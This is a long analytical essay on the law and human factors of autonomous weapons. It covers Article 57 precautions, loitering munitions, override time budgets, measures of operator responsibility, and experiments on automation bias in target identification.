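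Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, writes that for most of history, if the situation changed while a projectile was in the air, people accepted the harm as terrible but not immoral, since those who fired had done their best with what they knew. Devitt also notes that control over a projectile depends on how long it takes to arrive and what could go wrong on the way. A gunner aims a shell at a chosen place and it lands soon afterwards, but a loitering munition may fly for hours, and its user does not know exactly what it will hit. The comparison with artillery therefore becomes weaker the longer the flight lasts.

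The narrow reading also seems to let an army avoid the duty to cancel an attack by buying weapons that nobody can recall and switching off its cameras. The duty to choose weapons carefully prevents much of this. The ICRC argues that an attacker cannot use an autonomous weapon as an excuse for omitting a precaution that would have been feasible with another weapon. If another weapon would have let a person intervene before the strike, the attacker may have to use that weapon instead.

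Quéguiner takes a similar view of precision weapons. He argues that states have no duty to buy them, but must use them when they own them and it is practically possible. He acknowledges that most legal writers leave the choice of weapon to the attacker. If his argument is right and also applies to data links, an army with both recallable and unrecallable munitions available would need a good reason to send the unrecallable kind over a road that civilians use. An army that owned only unrecallable munitions could still use them if it met its other duties.

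### When an attack begins

Under the Protocol, any act of violence against the adversary is an attack, even a defensive one. This definition does not settle whether using a weapon that can strike several times is one attack or several, or the dispute over whether an attack begins when someone activates the weapon or when the weapon selects a target. The answers determine when people have to make their legal judgments.

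If the whole mission is one attack, the commander makes one judgment at activation, weighing the total expected civilian harm against the total expected military advantage. A large advantage from one strike could then offset serious civilian harm from another. If each strike is a separate attack that begins at selection, the attacker has to verify the target when there might be no person involved. Either a person must take part in selection, or the machine must verify the target.

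The ICRC holds that each strike is a separate attack and, like Boulanin and colleagues, that attacks begin at activation. The commander therefore has to judge every strike that could happen at any place or time during the mission. He may consider the strikes' advantages together only if they belong to a concerted operation, such as sending loitering munitions against the radars of a single air defence system. The ICRC reasons that people must make the legal assessments, and that with an autonomous weapon they can only do so before activation. This argument will not persuade anyone who doubts the first premise, but the ICRC also has a precedent in the 1996 rules on landmines, which apply several of the usual rules on attacks from the moment a mine is laid.

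Jensen's view also depends on when an attack starts. If an attack is launched at activation, the duty to cancel ends before a loitering munition has begun to search. If it is launched when the munition dives, the duty continues while the munition circles. Jensen may have the dive in mind, because he says that all autonomous weapons must be able to cancel an attack on evidence that they receive from outside or develop themselves. Taken literally, this would rule out a munition that nobody can recall and that cannot tell a bus from a lorry. Unlike supporters of human control, Jensen would let the machine cancel the attack.

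### What "feasible" adds

States and the ICRC generally take "feasible" to mean what is practicable or practically possible given the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Britain at first proposed a definition that mentioned the success of military operations. Critics feared this would let military interests come before humanitarian ones. Britain added humanitarian considerations when it ratified the Protocol. The ICRC's *Precautions in attack* lists factors that can affect what is feasible, including the urgency of destroying the target, how close civilians are, the risk to the attacker's own forces, the alternatives available and the need to keep some weapons for later.

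Attackers must take every feasible precaution, so better-equipped armies have to do more. A unit with a drone overhead can check a road in ways that a unit with binoculars cannot. What is feasible may also change from one day to the next, for instance if the enemy starts jamming the data link. People who make an honest mistake after taking every feasible precaution have not broken the rule, but negligent people have.

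The clause on cancelling an attack does not contain the word "feasible", although the ICRC describes the duty as doing everything feasible to cancel or suspend. The British declaration has much the same effect. Neither version requires an operator to stop an attack she cannot stop, so the dispute is about whether her commander should have put her in a position where she could not stop it.

### A school bus at minute 12

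Suppose a commander sends a munition to circle over a road for 30 minutes and attack army lorries. Its software cannot tell a lorry from a school bus. Drone pictures taken just before launch show no civilians. At minute 12 a school bus arrives, and at minute 14 the munition selects it and dives.

If an operator has a camera feed and a working abort command, both readings of Article 57 lead to the same result. She sees the bus at minute 12, so it is apparent that the munition may attack a civilian object, and she has two minutes to prevent it. The law requires her to cancel the attack or suspend it until the bus has gone.

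If she has the camera but no abort command, she can see what will happen but cannot stop the munition, so on the narrow reading she has not violated the duty to cancel. Any violation came earlier, when the commander chose an unrecallable munition for a road that civilians might use. But if she can radio a patrol near the road to hold the bus back, the duty of constant care seems to require her to do so.

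An operator who has an abort command but cannot see the road knows only that the munition is working. The bus never becomes apparent to her, so the duty to cancel, read literally, does not arise. The duty to verify might, because the ICRC says attackers must gather information up to the launch and, where feasible, during the attack. She and her commander may therefore be at fault if they had a spare drone and did not fly it. She may not need a camera, since she would know enough to abort if a lookout telephoned about the bus at minute 12.

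If nobody can monitor or override a weapon after launch, the commander has to make every legal judgment beforehand. The ICRC considers an attack indiscriminate if someone activates a weapon against military vehicles where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. Launching such a weapon at a school bus route on a weekday morning would therefore be unlawful, even if no bus came. If the road had been closed and unused for weeks, a strike that hit a bus might be a terrible accident but still lawful.

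The case is harder if the bus stops beside an army lorry and the munition selects the lorry. The lorry is still a lawful target, but somebody has to decide whether the expected harm to the children would be excessive compared with the military advantage of destroying it. A camera and an abort command help with that decision only if the operator also understands what the lorry is worth to the enemy.

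### Limits in place of watching

If the munition had switched itself off after ten minutes, much as Wood's anti-tank weapon does after an hour, it would never have met the bus. A simple model shows how much such limits can help. If civilian vehicles arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per hour, the probability that at least one arrives during a mission of t hours is:

P = 1 − e^(−λt)

With one vehicle an hour, the probability is about 39% for a 30-minute mission, 15% for ten minutes and 3% for two minutes. If only one vehicle a month uses the road, it is about 0.07% for 30 minutes. Choosing an empty road therefore lowers the probability much more than shortening the flight over a moderately busy one. A larger search area usually contains more roads, which raises λ. But real traffic is less random than this. School buses keep to timetables, and families may all flee at once when shelling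 begins, so a road that was quiet yesterday may be full during an attack.

The ICRC wants limits on the duration and area of a mission, the number of strikes and the kind of target, and it would allow autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. It would restrict targets to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, military radars and warships. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) illustrates the reason with a bus that carries soldiers but returns to civilian use before the strike. A tank will almost certainly still be a tank 30 minutes later, so its status needs less monitoring. But a school bus could pull up next to the tank, so limits on time and place are still needed.

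Alongside these limits, the ICRC wants users to be able to supervise the weapon, intervene and deactivate it as far as feasible. Where they cannot, it says the weapon must be able to destroy or neutralise itself, though even this mechanism does not by itself satisfy the duty to take precautions. The ICRC thinks limits are not enough for weapons that target people, and calls for a ban on them. A soldier can become a protected person within seconds by surrendering or being wounded, and a general target profile is unlikely to cover all the ways this can happen.

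States have relied on built-in limits before. A 1907 convention on sea mines required certain mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them. The 1996 landmine rules combined fencing and monitoring with limits on how long mines could work. A year later, most states decided this was inadequate for mines triggered by people and banned them, but they did not ban anti-vehicle mines. This history supports the ICRC's distinction between people and objects. It also suggests that time limits work best alongside some way of keeping civilians out.

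The ICRC acknowledges that existing law leaves some questions about autonomous weapons unresolved and that states disagree about which limits it already contains. Some of the restrictions the ICRC recommends, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, are therefore proposals for a new treaty.

### States that see no new duty

American and British officials have argued that the existing rules are enough. Jensen quotes Paul Ney, then the US Defense Department's general counsel, who said in 2019 that increasing human control "as such" is not an aim of the treaties. Ney saw human control as a useful way to protect civilians, and warned against new principles stigmatising technology that could protect them better. Britain told the Geneva talks that year that nobody had produced clear evidence that existing regulation was inadequate. It said that human control comes from many safeguards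 over a weapon's life, and that direct human involvement in every action may be neither practical nor desirable.

On this view, a weapon that cannot meet the current rules is already unlawful to use, and one that can meet them needs no further restriction. Jensen adds that Article 57 requires an analysis but does not specify that a human must perform it. He wants the law to require the best possible application, even if by a machine. Devitt's example of a child who walks into a building after launch shows the appeal of this position. If the projectile could detect the child and abort by itself, it would be perverse to object that no human gave the order.

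Greece and Germany, by contrast, hold that the law requires some human control over selecting and engaging targets. The ICRC points out that Article 57 addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who are people. Jensen replies that this includes the commanders who send an autonomous weapon into battle, so people remain responsible. The two positions overlap, because the ICRC allows machines to carry out technical tasks as long as a person judges whether their processes are good enough for the attack to be lawful, and Jensen expects states to test this before they field a weapon.

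They still disagree more about whether software can replace human judgment during the attack. Deciding whether harm is excessive is a less well-defined task than recognising a bus, and the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, whom Jensen also quotes, doubts that a system could learn it. The law uses vague terms that leave room for context, while a learning system needs precisely labelled examples.

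Some objections are to the phrase "meaningful human control" itself. Crootof cites the report of a 2015 Geneva meeting, which recorded doubts from several states and a warning that making it a legal criterion could introduce ambiguity into targeting law. She thinks the concept can add to the existing rules, as long as nobody uses it to weaken the protection those rules already give civilians.

### Who is bound

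The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Turkey are not parties to Additional Protocol I. The United States signed it in 1977 but has never ratified it. The Phalanx, Iron Dome and Harpy NG therefore all come from countries outside the treaty.

States that have not joined Additional Protocol I are still bound by its main rules on precautions. The ICRC considers the duties to verify targets and to cancel unlawful attacks part of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. Jensen, who disagrees with the ICRC about human judgment, also says that the precautions in Article 57(2) bind every state that uses weapons. Non-parties have more room to argue about the details, however, because they never accepted the treaty's wording. Some lawyers think that, at least in customary law, the duty to cancel arises only when the person carrying out the attack realises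 that it is unlawful.

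## How much time and influence an override needs

The duty to cancel an attack achieves little if the operator has only three seconds left, or would have approved the strike whatever her screen showed. The time an operator needs depends on how long each part of an override takes and how likely it is to succeed.

### A budget in seconds

An override has five steps. The operator notices that something is wrong, understands what it is, decides to intervene and sends a command, and then the weapon has to respond. She succeeds only if

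t_notice + t_understand + t_decide + t_send + t_respond ≤ W

where W is the window, the time from when the problem becomes visible to the last moment at which a command can still stop the weapon.

Suppose, with illustrative figures, that a warship fires automatically at incoming missiles. Its radar detects an object 20 kilometres away, flying straight at the ship at 700 metres per second. The object will arrive in 20,000 ÷ 700, or about 29 seconds. The system takes five seconds to track the object and classify it as a missile, and it must fire ten seconds before the object arrives. If the object is really a friendly jet, the operator has about 14 seconds to stop the shot.

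| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Notice the alert | 2 |
| Understand what the object is | 6 |
| Decide to stop the shot | 3 |
| Send the command | 1 |
| System responds | 1 |
| Total | 13 |

She succeeds with less than a second to spare. At 1,000 metres per second the object would arrive in 20 seconds. The system would still need 15 of them, so a speed increase of less than half would cut her time by almost two thirds, to five seconds. The ship would fire while she was still working out what the object was.

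In real engagements, operators have roughly this much time. *Ship Self-Defense System*, a description of US Navy equipment, puts the time between detecting an anti-ship missile and engaging it at less than a minute. The Exocet missiles that hit the frigate USS Stark in 1987 took almost two minutes to cover 20 nautical miles, according to War on the Rocks' *Red Sky in Morning*, while a modern Kalibr missile could cover the same distance in 45 seconds.

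A loitering munition flies for much longer, but its operator may still have little time to override it. If a bus turns into the road six seconds before impact, she has six seconds to act, even if she has been watching an empty road for two hours.

### One strike diverted, one not

Two American drone strikes show how much depends on the first step. People chose the targets in both strikes, so the cases test the override separately from a machine's choice of target. On 9 September 2015 a drone released a weapon at an Islamic State checkpoint in Syria, and then a motorcycle carrying civilians approached. The crew steered the weapon into an empty field, a manoeuvre known as "shift cold", according to the US Defense Department's account in the BBC's *How "shift cold" works*.

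On 29 August 2021 in Kabul, the American military fired a missile at a white Toyota that it took for a threat to the airport. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Lillis, Cohen and Bertrand, in *CIA warned children were possibly present seconds before US missile killed 10*, report that the CIA warned about civilians after the launch, only seconds before impact.

The Kabul crew could have had more time. The Air Force inspector general found evidence of a child on the video from two minutes before the launch, according to Coffee or Die's *'Evidence of a Child' Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*. The clues were fleeting, and the investigators, unlike the crew, knew what to look for when they replayed the video. But if somebody had noticed the child, two minutes would have been ample for the remaining steps of an override.

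### Chances multiply

Even with enough time, any step can fail. Suppose the operator has an 80% chance of noticing a mistake. If she notices it, she has a 90% chance of judging correctly that she should stop the weapon. Her command then has a 95% chance of getting through in time, and the weapon has a 99% chance of obeying it. These figures are also illustrative. The chance that the override works is

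0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.99 ≈ 0.68

so about a third of the mistakes go ahead, although no single step fails more than a fifth of the time. Each figure has to be the chance of success given that the earlier steps succeeded. Multiplying overall averages would be wrong if, for instance, the same jamming that blurs the video also blocks the command.

The product also shows which improvements would help most. A weapon that always responded to an override would raise the result only from 0.677 to 0.684, while raising the chance of noticing a mistake from 80% to 90% would bring it to 0.76. Adding a second watcher who independently noticed 80% of mistakes would bring it to 0.81, because the chance that at least one of them noticed would be 96%. But two people looking at the same blurred picture will tend to miss the same things, and a watcher in another building needs time to pass on a warning.

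An operator can also stop an attack that she should have allowed. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, counts human intervention among the risks that oversight has to reduce. Suppose a ship's system attacks 100 objects, of which 98 are missiles and two are airliners. An operator who stops 68% of the mistaken attacks saves 1.4 airliners on average. If she also wrongly stops 5% of the attacks on missiles, she lets about five missiles through. A navy might accept that result only if it had another layer of defence behind the first.

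### One operator, several weapons

An operator with one weapon can give it 60 seconds of every minute. With four weapons, each gets 15 seconds, and with ten, each gets six, before subtracting the time she needs to reorient after each switch.

Suppose she looks at each weapon's video feed for five seconds in turn, and a bus appears five seconds before the last moment at which noticing it would help. Even if a glimpse is enough, her chance of looking at the right feed in time is 2/n for n feeds, where n is at least two. That is 1 with two feeds, 0.5 with four and 0.2 with ten. The overall chance of a successful override falls from 0.68 to 0.34 with four weapons and 0.14 with ten.

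An alarm could direct her to the right feed. But if the software has misclassified the bus as a tank, an alarm that relies on the same software won't go off.

Robotics researchers estimate how many vehicles one person can handle with a formula called "fan-out", which Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, set out and criticise:

FO = NT/IT + 1

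Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle can go without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable, and interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to correct it. If the neglect time is 40 seconds and the interaction time is 10 seconds, one operator can handle five vehicles.

The formula assumes that vehicles never need help at the same moment and that the operator always knows which one needs her. Nehme and Cummings describe a correction that adds two waits to the interaction time, one while the operator deals with another vehicle and one before she notices a problem. If these waits add ten seconds in the example, her capacity drops from five vehicles to three.

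Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, found that including the time vehicles wait for the operator in a simulation cut the predicted capacity by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost situational awareness. Capacity still fell by 36% in a highly automated system where the operator only handled exceptions, as in supervised weapons. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010), in *Modeling Workload Impact*, also found that each vehicle waits longer when the operator is busier.

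One person can supervise larger numbers of machines for some tasks. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering and operations, reports that one person supervised 100 assorted robots in field trials for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, but that the workload repeatedly crossed an overload threshold. Supervising robots here means keeping a mission going. Fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate at once, allows for a vehicle that idles while it waits for help, but a munition may hit a bus before its supervisor attends to it. The number of weapons one person can safely supervise is therefore probably well below the number of vehicles she can keep busy.

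### What the screen has to show

A display can shorten or lengthen the first two steps of an override. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for UNIDIR, says that an interface should let the operator observe the system's status, predict its behaviour and direct what it does. These abilities all concern the weapon, and Puscas treats knowledge of the surroundings separately, under situational awareness. A good interface therefore has to help the operator both monitor the environment and override the machine.

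The operator needs a view of the surroundings that she can point where she wants. Studies of drone operators on reconnaissance missions found that they wanted to "fly the camera" and let the aircraft fly itself, so designers looked for interfaces that removed direct control of roll, pitch and yaw. The display should also show which mode the weapon is in, whether conditions are still within its limits and how to take over manually. Given the time budget, it should probably also count down to the last moment at which an abort will work.

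More information does not always help the operator. Some designers have proposed showing a probability, such as 87%, that an object is a legitimate target. Puscas asks whether 87% is enough to attack, what the other 13% means, and whether the screen should present the figure as certainty or as uncertainty. If the estimate is accurate, about 13 of every 100 such attacks will hit something else. The operator also needs to know whether that something is likely to be a decoy or a school bus, which she cannot learn from the percentage.

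Explanations of the software's reasoning also take up an operator's time. When she has time to study them, they can help her learn how a system behaves, but Puscas warns that some may add to her workload in intense combat. Four seconds spent reading why the software chose a target would take more than a quarter of the 14-second window on the warship.

A bad display can also cause the mistake. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, and Puscas attributes the misidentification partly to an overly complex display that made the crew think the aircraft was descending towards them.

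### Ways to stop a weapon

Abort mechanisms differ mainly in when they stop being useful:

- A veto before firing works until the deadline. Operators of the American Patriot air defence system had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution in 2003, when it shot down friendly aircraft.
- A ceasefire command stops further shots. The Phalanx gun has a manual override with which the operator can disengage a target, according to *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, but she cannot recall the rounds already in the air.
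- Diversion works after launch, as it did in Syria, if the weapon has a data link and a harmless place to land within reach.
- An automatic pause does not depend on the operator noticing anything. Puscas describes designs in which a system asks for input when it is uncertain, or stops altogether if someone suddenly replaces its operator.

These mechanisms can work together. If the warship's interceptor could destroy itself on command, its flight time would add to the operator's 14 seconds. An automatic pause works only when the software detects uncertainty, so it would not protect a bus that the software classified as a tank with high confidence.

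Every weapon has a point after which no command helps, so no weapon could meet a rule that required an override at every moment until impact. The chair's summary of the 2020 Geneva talks, which Puscas reprints, acknowledged that such a point might always exist and noted that requiring weapons to be deactivatable may go beyond what states require of the weapons they already use. A rule could instead require that the last useful moment for an override be as late as possible and that users know when it is.

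### Measuring the human share

An operator can have plenty of time and still have almost no influence on the outcome. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes measuring the operator's contribution by how uncertain the outcome remains once the machine's recommendation is known, since any remaining uncertainty must come from the human.

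The measure uses entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a foregone conclusion has none. For an outcome Z whose possible values have probabilities p(z), the entropy is

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

In the weapon example, Z is whether the weapon engages an object and Y is the machine's classification of that object as a target or not. The human share of causal responsibility is

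Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

where H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty about the outcome that is left when Y is known. The share is 0 if the machine's classification fully determines the outcome, and 1 if the outcome is independent of it.

Suppose the machine recommends firing half the time and holding fire half the time, and the operator follows either recommendation 95% of the time. The outcomes are also evenly split, so H(Z) is one bit. The remaining uncertainty is

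H(Z|Y) = −(0.95 log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 log₂ 0.05) ≈ 0.29

so she contributes about 0.29 of the one bit, or 29%. If she followed the machine 99% of the time, her share would be about 8%, and at 80% it would be 72%.

Douer and Meyer then work out what an ideally rational operator would do. They describe her ability and the machine's by detection sensitivity, which is the average difference between targets and other objects in the data each receives, relative to the spread of those data. In their numerical example, where a fifth of the objects are targets, her share drops below 20% once the machine's sensitivity is more than double hers, and is close to zero at three times hers. It rises again if her priorities are very different from those of the machine's designers, for example if she gives much more weight to avoiding hitting civilians. They conclude that simple demands to keep a human in the loop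 can be "misleading and futile".

This conclusion is a weaker argument against human control than it seems, because the operator's sensitivity depends on what she can see. An operator with a good camera may be much better than a heat sensor at telling a bus from a tank, and her share will then be large. Kakko's person in a box has no other information, so would rationally follow the machine every time and have a share of zero. The model therefore supports monitoring the environment, since it gives a reason to provide operators with independent information.

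The model also doesn't account for time. It can give the same score to an operator in the loop, who must approve an attack, and one on the loop, who can veto it, because both base their choices on the same information. If time runs out before the operator acts, however, the weapon fires only in the second case.

### Influence is not judgment

An operator who rolled a twenty-sided die for each recommendation and overrode the machine whenever a 1 came up would also follow it 95% of the time. Her share would be 29%, the same as that of an operator who rejected only the machine's mistakes. The share would be 100% for an operator who rejected half of all recommendations at random. It would be zero for one who reversed every recommendation, because anyone who knew the machine's output could predict her decisions.

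Douer and Meyer's theoretical operator does none of this, because they assume she knows how good the machine is and makes the best use of it. Real people may not know this or use the machine so well. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), Douer and Meyer asked 60 students to sort rectangles into two overlapping groups, long and short, as if they were inspecting factory products. A machine advised the students, and the experimenters varied both its accuracy and how hard the rectangles were to tell apart.

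| Student's ability | Machine's ability | Ideal human share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 69% | 77% |
| Low | High | 12% | 46% |
| High | Low | 87% | 85% |
| High | High | 47% | 60% |

The students with low ability and a good machine had almost four times the influence they should have had. They overestimated themselves and overruled the machine too often, so they did worse than it would have done alone. When Douer and Meyer repeated this condition with 30 other students, the measured share was 43%. The task involved no weapons, and each rectangle stayed on the screen for up to 30 seconds, so these figures should not be applied to combat. But they show that a higher share can accompany worse decisions.

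A valuable operator can also have a low share. If the machine makes one mistake in 1,000 and she catches it every time without ever overruling it wrongly, her share is only about 1% when its recommendations are evenly split, even though that one mistake might involve the school bus. ResQu is therefore useful for identifying operators who have no influence, and as a warning against blaming them. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) develops related measures for investigating past events. None of these measures can replace a count of how many mistakes the operator stopped and how many correct decisions she overruled.

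### Adding control up

In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) instead propose a single score for meaningful human control. They designed it for cyber weapons, though most of its components would apply to any autonomous weapon. Assessors rate a system from 0 to 1 on five dimensions, multiply each rating by a weight and add up the results.

| Dimension | Weight | Rating of 0 | Rating of 1 |
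|---|---|---|---|
| Understand | 0.25 | No documented study of the system's behaviour | Behaviour known across all conditions of use |
| Predict | 0.25 | Target selection opaque to the user | User can list the targets in advance |
| Override | 0.30 | No way to abort | Abort always available to a named operator |
| Time | 0.10 | Action visible only when irreversible | Hours or more to intervene |
| Audit | 0.10 | No record survives | Outsiders can review the records |

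The pass mark is 0.875 in the main example and rises to 0.98 for wholly civilian targets. Eleven known cyber operations, including the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme, scored between 0.19 and 0.66. A hypothetical, well-governed defensive system scored 0.91.

Nayak and colleagues call the weights illustrative and say they found no published survey of experts to support them. They also chose the pass mark. They assumed that the military advantage must be at least 15 times the harm, a ratio that no court has adopted, and converted this ratio into a minimum rating for override, although nothing in the law of proportionality connects the two. These choices do not affect the verdict on the 11 operations, because each falls short on all five dimensions. The verdict on the imaginary system is fragile, since three instances of an AI model using the same rating scale gave it 0.80 to 0.82,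 which is a fail.

A more basic problem is that adding the scores lets strength in one dimension make up for weakness in another. Nayak and colleagues point out that a system rated 0.60 for override and perfect on everything else would score 0.88 and pass. Because time has a low weight, a weapon that gave its operator no time to intervene but was otherwise perfect would score 0.90. Its override would never work, since an override takes a chain of steps and fails if any one of them does. The score also has no dimension for whether anyone is watching the target area.

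Nayak and colleagues therefore also require assessors to check each dimension against its own minimum. This closes the gap, but it makes the weighted sum redundant, because any system that meets all five minimums reaches the pass mark, whatever the weights. The minimums would also be hard for defensive weapons to meet. The warship's operator, for example, would fail on time alone because she has only 14 seconds.

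## Do people who watch a machine catch its mistakes?

The earlier example assumed an 80% chance that an operator notices a weapon's mistake. No experiment has measured that chance in combat, but laboratory work since the 1940s shows some of what raises and lowers it. Recent studies seem to conflict. In one, people gave up their own judgment in about two-thirds of cases when a robot randomly disagreed with them. In another, Israeli military personnel trusted AI less than they trusted human analysts. The difference is probably due partly to how much the participants could see for themselves.

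### Long watches and sudden takeovers

The oldest finding is that attention declines during a long watch. During the Second World War, British radar operators searching for submarines missed more echoes the longer they had been on watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem with a blank clock face. A pointer moved round it in small steps, one a second, and occasionally jumped two steps. Volunteers watched it for two hours and pressed a key whenever they saw a double jump. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and roughly a quarter in each half hour after that. When people alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, their performance did not decline.

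If the early decline Mackworth found applies to the operator who has watched an empty road for two hours, she lost much of her alertness within the first 30 minutes. Relieving her every half hour would help, but watching one weapon continuously would then take at least two people.

Another problem is that people understand a situation less well when they supervise a machine instead of making the decisions themselves. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied this in 1995 with a car navigation task. Some participants chose routes by themselves, and others used an expert system whose role ranged from giving advice to deciding everything. Then the system failed and everyone had to decide alone. Those who had worked with full automation took longer to decide. They had noticed the information on the screen about as well as the others but understood its meaning less well. This loss of understanding was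 smaller at intermediate levels of automation, where people still took part in the decisions.

An operator who had only been supervising could therefore see the bus on her screen and still be slow to realise that the munition is about to hit it. The effect Endsley and Kiris found lengthens the second step of an override, understanding, even if the operator completes the first on time.

### Automation bias

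Sharkey based his objection to approving a machine's choices on automation bias, which leads to two kinds of error. An operator makes an error of omission if she misses the bus because no alarm went off. She makes an error of commission if she approves a strike on it because her screen labels it a tank.

Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and Mark Burdick tested both kinds of error with students in a simulated cockpit. Some students had a computer aid that announced most events but missed a few, and the rest had only the instruments, which were always right. When the aid missed an event, the students who had it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about two thirds of the time.

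The US Navy encountered this problem while designing the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that people can redirect in flight. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested how much help a controller should get in choosing which missile to send to a new target. They trained 64 engineering students for an hour and a half and gave them printed mock-ups of the controller's display. One version showed a table of missile data, and the other marked the computer's suggested solutions on the same table. The test showed a potential for automation bias, and more automation did not necessarily improve performance, so the designers kept automation of this decision to a minimum.

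Their reasoning applies to other weapons too. A computer can quickly rule out missiles that lack the fuel or the right warhead, and people lose nothing by letting it do so. Choosing the best of the remaining missiles may depend on information the computer does not have, such as an intelligence report that another target is about to appear. Cummings and Guerlain expected problems if the computer made this choice and the controller only approved or vetoed it, because she would have skipped the thinking that could have helped her see the choice was wrong.

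More reliable machines can make the bias worse. A review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made significantly more of these errors when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. This is a problem for weapons because an operator whose software is wrong about one target in ten gets regular practice in correcting it, while one whose software is wrong about one in 1,000 may go months without seeing a mistake. The more reliable weapon will still make far fewer errors overall, unless the operator's lapses cancel the gain.

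People can also trust machines too little. Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is better than one's own judgment. An operator with this tendency would stop some mistaken attacks but would stop sound ones too.

### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

Most early experiments were small, and few involved the use of force. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave a military task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants used a few features of an aircraft's shape to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and only seven or ten seconds to look at it.

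Participants gave an answer and then usually received advice, which was right or wrong at random. The advice came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and the adviser had either undergone extensive testing or was still being tested. Participants could then change their answer.

Participants switched their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. The estimated chance of switching to follow the AI was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. With AI advice, people who got every practice round right switched about 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

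Switching is only an indirect measure of automation bias, because someone who switches may be correcting a mistake. The participants were also poor at the task, getting an average of 2.65 out of five practice rounds right, when guessing would have produced 2.5. People who can barely do a task have good reason to listen to anyone who claims to be better at it, so the experiment is weaker evidence about skilled operators.

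### A robot that disagreed at random

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, made the stakes more vivid by showing participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. They also asked participants to treat the task as if lives depended on it.

In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each. Every photograph carried a symbol that marked the people there as enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory whether it had been marked as showing enemies or civilians. A robot gave its opinion, the participant answered again, and finally the participant either fired a missile or withdrew. The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes. It had no access to the photographs,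 and it disagreed with the participant in half of the rounds regardless of whether the participant was right.

| | 135 students in a laboratory | 423 volunteers online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Changed the identification when it disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed the decision on killing when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
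| Kept the identification when it agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |

The robot's appearance made little difference. Students responded the same way to a life-sized humanoid in the room and to a projection of it, and online volunteers reversed their answers almost as often for a plain machine that displayed text (65.1%) as for an expressive humanoid (67.9%). People's confidence in their first answer mattered more. Students who kept that answer had been about 66% confident in it, compared with about 49% for those who changed it. In both groups, people were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, so they resisted advice to kill somewhat more than advice to hold fire.

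Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and the participants certainly did worse because of it. But their behaviour was less foolish than it looks. Suppose someone knows that she is right 65% of the time and believes that the robot is right 80% of the time. If they disagree, and their errors are independent, the chance that the robot is the one who is right is

(0.80 × 0.35) / (0.80 × 0.35 + 0.20 × 0.65) ≈ 0.68

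so she should switch. The online volunteers did rate the robot as better at the task than themselves. Their error was to believe this without evidence, and the experiment gave them no way to find out, because nobody told them which answers had been right and the symbol had gone from the screen. Kakko's person in a box is in a similar position. An operator with a live camera can look again.

### Cadets at West Point

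In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) repeated the aircraft experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of a similar age from the nine-country sample who had been to university.

The researchers looked for automation bias only in the easier rounds, in which people could check the AI's advice against what they had seen. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and the civilians in 9.0%. These percentages are out of all the easier rounds, including those in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex, knowledge of AI and practice scores.

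The cadets switched nearly twice as often for a tested adviser as for an untested one, and it hardly mattered whether the adviser was a human or an AI. Neither factor changed the civilians' switching much.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias. I doubt that all of these were rejections, because the figure counts anyone who did not switch after correct advice as having rejected it. The analysis covers 516 rounds for the cadets, about as many as I would expect if it included every easier round with AI advice, even those in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who kept a right answer after the AI agreed with it would be counted as averse to algorithms. The finding on wrong advice does not have this problem.

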